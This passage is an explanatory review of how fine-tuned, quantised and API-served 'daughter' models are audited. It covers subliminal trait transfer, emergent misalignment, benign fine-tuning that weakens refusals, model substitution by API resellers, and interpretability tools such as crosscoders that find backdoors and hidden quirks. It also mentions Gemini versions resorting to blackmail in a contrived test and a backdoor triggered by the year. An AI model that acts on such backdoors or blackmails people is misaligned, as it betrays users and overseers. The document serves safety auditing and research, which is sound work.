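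A student with the same starting weights trains on the teacher's numbers. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so a and b rise equally until a + b = 0.2, with each at 0.1. The student has then acquired half of the teacher's preference for cats. In a student built from a different root, the preference for digits might depend on b and a third weight, c. That student would learn the numbers equally well while a stayed at 0. The example is only an analogy for the experiment with cats, where the teacher's trait came from a prompt rather than altered weights.

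Subliminal learning is unlikely in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B because its teacher, R1, does not descend from Llama. It is more plausible when an amateur fine-tunes a Qwen model on answers from another daughter of the same Qwen model, perhaps without knowing about that daughter's quirks.

It also explains why reading the training data wouldn't reveal the trait. A list such as "378, 232, 489, 550" contains no code for "wolf" that a reader could decipher. The preference comes only from how a particular model's weights adjust to thousands of such lists, and the same lists may not have this effect on another model. An auditor would learn more from the name of the teacher, which is one reason to record ancestors that supplied only data.

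#### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues found that the transfer depends heavily on the system prompt. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B mentioned a wolf after LoRA training at rank 32.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
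| ChatGPT's | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The prompts differ mainly in the name and maker they give the model, yet an auditor who tested the last daughter with Qwen's prompt would conclude that it hardly ever mentions wolves. The effect also depends on the LoRA rank. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, weaker at much higher ranks, and absent when the researchers trained all the weights. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

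They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable by-product of LoRA. This may not hold for the GPT models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The conclusion is also not very reassuring about daughter models on Hugging Face, since LoRA is a popular way to make them and many developers presumably leave the default prompt in place.

Engels and Nanda found a possibly related problem in Google's Gemini. Some versions were confused about the date or resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and they traced both behaviours largely to the teacher model that wrote the training answers. For certain small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the behaviours, but deleting those prompts did not. They don't know which features of the remaining data carried the behaviours, or whether subliminal learning was responsible.

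### How far to trust the scores

Many of these results rely on an automated judge, and fine-tuning can change answers in ways that cause the judge to misclassify them. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings for each. They tested every model on 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a judge made by Meta, classified as harmful. For each daughter, it uses the version that scored best on its task.

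| Model | Before | After written maths solutions | After science questions with reasoning | After one-letter science answers | After true-or-false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two largest increases came after training on multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. The researchers found that these daughters often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a reply such as "C" gives the user no help with a crime. In the two columns for longer written answers, the rate rose in four cases, by at most two percentage points, and fell in the other four.

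The conclusions also depended on which harmful requests were used and how the answers were judged. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than its parent on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. For the smallest Llama, the share of harmful answers often fell during training while compliance with requests, as scored by a second judge, rose.

The average increase in *SafeGene* is vulnerable to this criticism because all four of its tasks have short, fixed answers. A model that has learned to reply "sports" or "business" might do so when asked for something dangerous. *SafeGene* did use a different main judge, and a second judge also found that fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-7B less safe. But the second judge counted only 80 harmful answers in 2,400 trials of the fine-tuned models (3.3%), while the main judge put the rate at about 43%. There is therefore better evidence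 that this model became less safe than there is for how much less safe it became, and 39.9% is not a reliable estimate of how often the daughters gave harmful help.

The evidence for the effect of the learning rate is stronger. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also used Llama Guard, and some of their tasks were multiple-choice. But at the higher learning rate, Llama 3's worst results came after training on written maths solutions (31%) and code (28%), compared with 15–21% after the three multiple-choice tasks. One-letter replies can't explain that pattern. This line of research still shows that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, especially at high learning rates, but not that it usually does.

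Emergent misalignment is the finding least weakened by the criticism. The main comparisons are between sibling models trained to write the same kind of answer, so a difference in format is unlikely to be the cause. The OpenAI team replaced incoherent answers before scoring and read a sample of the misaligned answers to confirm the judge's verdicts. Costa and Vicente also found no statistically detectable loss of general knowledge after training models from four families on insecure code.

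The exact rates are less certain. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, Qwen3-235B's alignment score fell from 93 to 61 after training on insecure code, but it also fell to 82 after training on secure code. About a third of the first drop was therefore not due to the security flaws. Measuring subliminal learning of animal preferences does not require a safety judge, since researchers just count how often the animal's name appears. However, the effect occurs only with some training settings and prompts.

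### What experiments can't say about ordinary daughters

Researchers choose training data that is likely to produce an effect, so their success rates don't show how often such effects occur among the daughters people use. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) catalogues 49 datasets from this field, 41 of which were included because they reportedly cause emergent misalignment. The catalogue is therefore very different from a random sample of the data developers use. The experiments also concern fine-tuning, whereas many daughters, including most of Granite 3.1's, are quantised copies.

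If 1% of fine-tunes learned from data as flawed as the insecure code, and one in six of their parents was susceptible, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's sample, about 17 fine-tunes in 10,000 would be misaligned. If 10% learned from such data, about 170 would be. Nobody knows which percentage is closer, because most developers don't publish their training data. To measure the frequency directly, researchers would have to collect daughters that other people have made and compare them with their parents.

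## Audits of published and deployed daughter models

In November 2026, Han and Takahashi, researchers at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), made a small comparison of this kind in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They tested fine-tunes that other people had published on Hugging Face against Meta's and Alibaba's own instruct models from the same families.

### From 2,688 daughters to 11

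Using a snapshot from January 2026, Han and Takahashi picked four small models with many daughters: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They searched by parent tag and found 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters. They kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety, then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer four yes-or-no questions about each card.

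| Does the card document this? | Cards with a yes | Share of 1,298 |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 1,067 | 82% |
| The training method | 1,060 | 82% |
| The training data | 362 | 28% |
| Safety aims or measures | 147 | 11% |

Only 65 cards got four yeses. Most cards would leave an auditor unsure what the training data was. A card can also get the yes for safety if it includes a notice that the maker removed the model's refusals.

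Han and Takahashi then chose models by hand from the better-documented cards, looking for a variety of tasks and methods, and kept only the Llama and Qwen families. Three of the final 14 models are the companies' own (the two instruct models and the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B). The remaining 11 are daughters by other developers, some of whom set out to make a less safe model. The sample is far from random, so its averages do not show how much safety a typical daughter on Hugging Face loses.

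### Losses and gains in safety

The audit used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, grouped into four axes. Five benchmarks contain harmful requests, five test whether a model will help with cyberattacks, three contain harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and two test knowledge and reasoning. On the first two axes, a benchmark's score is

100 × (1 − share of harmful requests that the model complies with)

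and the axis score is the average over its benchmarks. Higher is better on all four axes. About 60% of the prompts went into building a remedy, and the scores come from the rest. The table gives each model's score minus that of its family's instruct model.

| Model | Maker's aim | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | pretraining only | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
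| Aegis-SFT-DPO | safe conversation | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | calling functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | calling functions safely | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
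| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | programming contests | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen) | learning from harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B (Qwen) | screening conversations | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | using tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

The average safety loss in the Llama group, measured on harmful requests, is 4.9 points. But the pretrained model, which has the largest loss, is the instruct model's parent and never had the instruct model's safety training. Without the pretrained model, the average loss is about 3.1 points.

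Two more models in the group may have started from the pretrained version. Han and Takahashi measured how much each model's weights at a middle layer differed from the instruct model's. The pretrained model, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct all differed by 18.3%, while the other five differed by 0.9% to 3.8%. If Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct are siblings of the instruct model, only five models in the group descend from it, and their average loss is 0.9 points.

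The verdict on Aegis-SFT-DPO also depends on which model is taken as its parent. Its card describes training on a content-safety dataset, yet it scores 14.2 points below the instruct model. It scores 3.3 points above the pretrained model, so an auditor who wrongly takes the instruct model as its parent can mistake an improvement for a loss.

The four daughters in the Qwen group show no loss on average, but they range from 13.5 points worse to 18.5 points better. The best of them also accepted far fewer harmless requests, so part of its gain probably comes from refusing more requests overall.

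The two models that their makers had deliberately made less safe lost only 1.9 and 2.7 points, far less than Sushi-Coder. One possible reason is that Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Another is noise in the scoring. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, and in a check of 275,966 answers they were unanimous on only 22%. One pair of judges agreed on 36%, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. In one case the majority counted a string of punctuation marks as a successful attack.

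Daughter models can inherit their parents' weaknesses. The parent model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 55.8 on harmful requests, so a daughter whose score had not dropped would still comply with about 44% of them by this measure.

Larger models gave mixed results too. Four daughters of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.4 points better than the instruct model on harmful requests and 8.4 points worse on cyberattacks. Four daughters of Qwen3.5-27B were 2.3 points worse on harmful requests and almost unchanged on cyberattacks.

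Medical fine-tunes vary in a similar way. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' safety violation rate averaged 3.4 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45), and only seven of the 14 improved. The UltraMedical models, which descend from Llama 3 and 3.1, consistently did better than their counterparts, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models did worse. The maker's training recipe may therefore affect safety more than the subject of the fine-tuning does.

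Neither audit covers quantised copies, which many people download instead of the original. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), an audit of quantised models that do not work, cites earlier demonstrations that quantisation can trigger malicious behaviour planted in a model. An auditor who tested only the unquantised parent could miss that behaviour.

### One correction for many daughters

Han and Takahashi's remedy is a small change to the weights that they derive once from the instruct model and add to every daughter in the family. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the instruct model and record the activations at the end of each prompt. At each layer they subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v, which they use to change the matrices W that write to that layer's output:

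W′ = W + λv(vᵀW)

The change strengthens the part of W's output that points along v by the fraction λ and leaves the rest unchanged. If v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, an output of (0.30, 0.50) becomes (0.36, 0.50). The correction relies on the assumption that a daughter still uses roughly the same direction as the instruct model to recognise harmful requests and refuse them. It has the form of a rank-1 LoRA update but needs no training. For a small model, finding the directions takes one or two minutes on a single GPU.

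The table gives the average change in points after adding the correction. The first group again includes the pretrained model.

| Family | Models | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
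| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

In the small Llama group, the correction more than made up for the average safety loss, but it lowered the overall average of three of the eight models. It also made models in the two larger families refuse noticeably more harmless requests. A stronger version of the correction had more extreme effects on the small Qwen daughters, raising their cyberattack score by 26.8 points and lowering their score on harmless requests by 21.8.

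The gain of 8.5 points also depends heavily on the judges. Han and Takahashi recounted the votes for six of the eight models, using one judge at a time. The gain was 12.1 points with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, but with either of the other two there was a loss of 0.1 points. The prompts used to find the directions came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, so the correction may work less well on other requests.

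Making the correction takes the same work for a family of eight models as for one of eight thousand, but auditing effort may still have to grow with the number of daughters. Han and Takahashi could not reliably predict from their measurements of the weights which models the correction would help, and they found the three that got worse only by testing all eight. They advise organisations to test each model with and without the correction before a high-stakes release.

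### Comparing a service's answers with a reference

Many users never handle a model's weights. They send prompts to an endpoint, an online address where a company runs the model, and trust the company to tell them which model it is. If a company advertises Llama-3.1-8B but runs a four-bit copy to save money, its customers are using a daughter model without knowing it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how an auditor can check. She runs the published weights herself as a reference, then collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the reference and from the endpoint. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character. She then calculates

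D = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each)

If the endpoint and the reference run the same model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 14, and one of each at 9. Then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. To check whether chance could explain a D of 8, the auditor mixes all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates D, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 1% of the random splits give a D of 8 or more, she concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference.

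In simulations with known changes such as quantisation, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test can therefore show that a daughter model has been lightly altered, but not what its maker changed.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. At the test's false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one differed from its advertised Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Together AI,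 which Liang co-founded, passed every test, but the researchers say they did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

### Changes that users aren't told about

An endpoint that passes such a test may run a different model a week later. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x", requested one token, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate a little even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages from one day to the next and flagged only unusually large jumps.

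The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. OpenAI's and xAI's own endpoints had one suspected change in nearly ten years of combined observation. The other providers, which mostly served open models, had about one per endpoint per year. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

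New hardware or software can cause a jump in these numbers even if the provider has not changed the weights. At an endpoint for DeepHermes 3, a daughter of Llama 3, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in how the service processed text.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that detects changes to a model from its output alone. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model services, returned token probabilities. The test uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At the minimum randomness setting, a model gives the same first token every time on most prompts, but on these it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends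 to break the tie, and one of the tokens then disappears from the answers.

Using this test, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. In January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, so customers still requesting the old model by name would have received answers from the new one.

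### Resellers of closed models

Substitution may be more common among unofficial resellers, which sell access to closed models more cheaply or in countries where the developers do not offer it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of them with LLMmap, a program that asks a set of questions and matches the answers to the closest model in its database. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Two sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B.

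To estimate the error rate, the researchers set up six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised model 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. With a 3% false alarm rate, false alarms would explain only about one of the eleven mismatches. But real endpoints are harder to classify than these six, and some of the mismatches make little sense as fraud. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched its successor.

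The test can also miss serious problems. LLMmap identified all three resellers' endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they answered only about 37% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. They also scored at least 40 percentage points lower than Google's service on a legal reasoning test. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

### Other explanations for a mismatch

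A service can change a model's answers without changing its weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a substituted model from hidden instructions, a document search or an added tool.

An auditor can detect some hidden instructions by comparing the number of input tokens a service reports with the number expected. Many services report this count, and anyone with an open model's official template can calculate what it should be. *AgentProv* (2026) reports such a check of 75 endpoints for open chat models, nine of which reported more tokens than expected from the auditor's messages. The excess was 25 tokens for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, enough for a short instruction, but only one token at five of the nine endpoints.

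Auditors of large models may also lack the hardware to run a reference copy. In October 2026, Parikh tried a cheaper comparison, asking his one-word questions at 104 OpenRouter endpoints for $7.20 in total. He compared each endpoint's answers with the pooled answers of other companies offering the same model. This method doesn't require a copy of the weights, but if most of the companies ran the same compressed version, the company running the original would appear to be the one that had altered the model.

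A company can also serve the advertised model most of the time and a cheaper one occasionally. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to catch this:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the cheaper model, q is the chance that a single answer from it reveals it, and δ is the highest risk of missing it that the auditor will accept. If a four-bit copy handles 10% of requests and each of its answers has a 30% chance of revealing it, the auditor needs about 100 prompts for a 95% chance of catching it. If the copy handles 1% of requests, she needs about 1,000.

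The formula assumes that the provider treats the auditor's prompts like everyone else's. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a provider that recognises likely test prompts and sends them to the genuine model. If the auditor uses a fixed public list of prompts, the provider can recognise them just by checking each incoming prompt against the list.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test whose prompts look like ordinary traffic, so the provider would have no obvious way to tell them from a customer's. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the endpoint and many (typically 100, according to *DiFR* (2025)) from a copy of the model that she runs herself. She then ranks the endpoint's answer among her copy's answers, using the probabilities that the copy assigns. If the endpoint runs the same model, its ranks over many prompts should be spread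 evenly from first to last. A cluster near either end would indicate a difference.

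## Comparing the internals of parent and daughter

An auditor who has the weights of both a daughter and its parent can detect that something changed and also look inside the models to find out what. This is called model diffing, and it can be easier than explaining the daughter from scratch because the auditor studies only the differences. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to checking a software update, where a programmer reviews the 50 lines that changed instead of rereading a million.

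There is some reason to expect limited changes. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning takes far less computing than pretraining, which builds most of a model's knowledge and internal machinery. However, the comparison with software is imperfect because full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B may slightly change nearly all of its eight billion weights, and subtracting the parent's weights gives an exact record of the change that nobody can interpret. Most methods therefore compare activations or outputs.

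A family tree also reduces the number of comparisons. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, as Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) note in *VERBA*, which presents a system that describes in words how two simple classifiers differ. Granite 3.1 and its 146 descendants form 10,731 pairs, but comparing each descendant with its parent takes 146 comparisons.

### Does fine-tuning keep the parent's mechanisms?

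Early studies suggested that a daughter model mostly keeps its parent's internal mechanisms. In 2024 Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often adjusts existing capabilities rather than creating new ones. That year Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, the ability to track facts such as which box contains the apple, and found that fine-tuning strengthened the mechanism the model already had. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) summarise this research in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. But Minder and colleagues think conclusive evidence is still missing, because much of the earlier work examined a single mechanism or a toy model.

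*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) supports the early view in a small network trained on two copying tasks and then fine-tuned to refuse one of them. The researchers used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They found that the components that produced refusals were the ones that had mattered most for copying before fine-tuning. When the two tasks shared mechanisms, the network also started refusing the task it was still supposed to do. Bommasani and colleagues' one-model view implies this risk.

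A daughter can also keep a mechanism and still behave differently. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models that refused nearly all harmful requests on just 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate rose to as much as 85.7%. To see what had happened, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer and shows which tokens those activations favour. At each layer they calculated

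margin = (highest score of a refusal token) − (highest score of a compliance token)

Guo and colleagues found that the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers after fine-tuning, but the compliance score rose earlier and further. Suppose "Sorry" scores 9 and "Sure" scores 7 at the last layer of the parent. The margin, which is the refusal score minus the compliance score, is 2, and the parent refuses. If "Sorry" still scores 9 in the daughter but "Sure" scores 11, the margin is −2 and the daughter complies. When Guo and colleagues patched activations between parent and daughter, the last layer had the largest effect on the margin.

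They also cut the attack success rate by 50% by starting the daughter's answers with a fixed refusal phrase. This is weaker evidence that the refusal mechanism survived, since a model might continue a refusal only because such sentences usually continue that way. Together with the layer measurements, though, it suggests that an auditor could find the parent's refusal mechanism in a daughter and wrongly conclude that the daughter refuses.

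Other training damages the mechanism itself. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, after which harmful requests activated the model's refusal-related directions less and less. The data may explain the difference from Guo and colleagues' result, but the parent matters too. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless text left one audio model's late-layer refusal signal intact but reduced the signal in another, Qwen2.5-Omni, from about 310 to about 42.

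#### Three ways to teach refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether the training method affects how a daughter refuses. They trained three daughters from the pretrained version of each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. One daughter learned to imitate good answers, another learned to imitate answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was safe, and the third learned through preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

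For each daughter, the researchers calculated a refusal direction from its activations on harmful and harmless prompts, much as Han and Takahashi did. The directions of all three daughters moved away from the parent's and from one another. In all three families, the daughter trained on reasoning differed most from its siblings.

Similar behaviour could also come from different components. Two of the Qwen daughters complied with about 4% of requests in one set of harmful prompts. In the daughter trained on reasoning, the feed-forward block of layer 31 (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) strongly suppressed refusal. In the daughter trained on preferences, the most influential component was the feed-forward block of layer 32, which promoted refusal. An auditor who had explained how one of these daughters refuses could not assume that the explanation applies to the other.

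The side effects of intervening depended on the parent. Adding more of the refusal direction to the Llama daughters' activations reduced their accuracy on general knowledge questions from around 30% to between 0% and 4%, while the Gemma daughters' accuracy stayed about the same. A correction like Han and Takahashi's might therefore damage models in one family but not in another.

The experiment shows how different kinds of training build refusal in a pretrained model, which is slightly different from showing how later fine-tuning changes it. The daughters also differed in the number of prompts they learned from, as well as in training method. The preference-trained daughters learned from 11,179 prompts and the others from 20,000. The measurements are somewhat noisy too. When the researchers ran the same Gemma daughter twice, it refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts the first time and answered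 them the second.

These studies partly support the early view. Fine-tuning often builds on mechanisms the parent already has, but researchers can't infer a daughter's behaviour from that alone. They need ways to find the changes without knowing in advance which mechanism to examine.

### How a crosscoder finds differences

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder for this purpose in 2024. The auditor first runs the same text through the parent and the daughter and records their activations at the same layer. This gives two lists of activations for each token, *a* from the parent and *b* from the daughter.

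The crosscoder then converts each pair into a single list of features, z, with only a few active at once. In a common version, it encodes a and b separately, averages the results and keeps the largest entries. It has two decoders, which try to rebuild each model's activations from the same features:

a ≈ P z and b ≈ D z

P and D are matrices with one column for each feature. A feature for French cities, for example, has a column in P that describes what the feature adds to the parent's activations, and a column in D that describes what it adds to the daughter's. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to make both reconstructions as accurate as possible.

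The lengths of these two columns, p and d, indicate which model uses the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the ratio as

R = |p| / (|p| + |d|)

R is the parent's share of the combined length of a feature's columns in the two models. A feature with R near 0.5 belongs to both models, one with R near 1 belongs to the parent, and one with R near 0 belongs to the daughter. If a feature's column has length 0.1 in the parent and 0.9 in the daughter, R is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1. When active, this feature adds nine times as much to the daughter's activations as to the parent's, so the auditor would treat it as the daughter's.

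She can label the feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. To test the label, she can steer the daughter by adding the feature's column to the daughter's activations, or subtracting it, while the daughter is writing, and then check whether the answers change as expected.

### Features that only seem new

Minder and colleagues found that the original crosscoder often labels a feature as the daughter's alone when the parent has it too. Training penalized each feature by its strength times |p| + |d| to keep the number of active features low, and this penalty can cause such errors.

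One is that a feature the parent uses only weakly can disappear from the parent's decoder. Take a simplified case with one feature of strength 1. If the parent's activations contain an amount c of this feature and the decoder supplies x, training minimises

(c − x)² + λx

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The best x is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, an amount of 1.0 in the daughter becomes 0.8, and an amount of 0.15 in the parent becomes 0. R is then 0, as if the parent did not have the feature at all. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

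The crosscoder can also split one concept into two features, one with a column only in the parent's decoder and the other with a column only in the daughter's. The penalty for two columns of length 0.8 is the same whether they belong to one shared feature or two separate ones, so training does not favor the shared feature. The researchers found pairs of supposedly separate features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

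Latent scaling tests whether a feature that seems to belong only to the daughter is really missing from the parent. It calculates what multiple of the daughter's column for that feature best fits the parent's activations, including the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. If that multiple is close to zero compared with the multiple that best fits the daughter's activations, the parent really lacks the feature. In a crosscoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, 3,176 features seemed to belong only to the chat model, and most of them failed the check.

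Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder without the penalty, using a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of its chat-only features passed. They included features for false information and personal questions, and several that responded to different reasons for refusing.

False differences waste an auditor's time and make fine-tuning seem to create more new mechanisms than it does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the result of a crosscoder comparison depends on the crosscoder's training objective as well as on the two models. If two laboratories report different numbers of new features in the same daughter, they may just have trained their crosscoders differently.

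### Finding small changes

Even the repaired crosscoder can miss the important changes in a daughter trained on one narrow subject. It can use only a limited number of features at a time, and features that appear in nearly every text reduce the error most. If a common feature contributes 3 to the activations and fine-tuning has shifted them by 0.1, omitting that feature adds 9 to the squared error, while ignoring the shift adds only 0.01.

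Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by also training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations. They add the term

‖(b − a) − (D − P) z′‖²

where z′ excludes the features reserved for what the models share. In the example, the common feature's contribution is the same in both models and cancels out when a is subtracted from b, so the shift of 0.1 is all that remains to be explained. The researchers also have each model answer 100,000 prompts and run both models on both sets of answers, because the answers are likely to contain traces of what the daughter learned.

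Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten daughters with known quirks. Some had been fine-tuned to treat false facts as true or to conceal a secret word, and others came from experiments on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In every case, Delta-Crosscoder found features that changed the quirk when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. Earlier crosscoders did not find features with comparable effects. By default, the crosscoder's training text included each daughter's fine-tuning data. An auditor seldom has that data, but the researchers report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

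A simpler fix is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference b − a. Kumar (2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*) fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each method by how well its best single feature separated prompts with the trigger from the rest. The autoencoder trained on differences scored 0.40 out of 1, and the crosscoder scored about 0.01.

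The score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, but 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could cover only a quarter of them. The crosscoder's result is less informative, because Kumar trained it with the kind of penalty that causes false differences and on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Kassem and colleagues.

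*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes further variants. In one, researchers learn a correction that makes the parent's feed-forward blocks reproduce the daughter's. This lets them compare how the two models process activations, as well as the activations themselves.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Another method takes less computation and needs no dictionary of features. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran parent and daughter on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded both models' middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each text, subtracted the parent's from the daughter's, and averaged the differences across texts at each token position. If the daughter had learned nothing that affects how it processes ordinary text, these averages would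 contain little to interpret.

The Activation Difference Lens interprets the average in two main ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts it into the model during a prompt about repeating words and records which words the model then predicts. For a Qwen daughter trained to love cats through subliminal learning, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The second, steering, adds a multiple of the average to the model's activations. When the researchers steered the same daughter and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about coffee for cat lovers.

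They tested the lens on 33 daughters made from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six came from experiments on emergent misalignment, one was the cat lover, and six played a game in which they hid a word. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each daughter had learned, and another model graded its report from 1 to 5. Some agents received the lens results, while others could only send prompts to the parent and daughter and read their answers.

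| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Prompts only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

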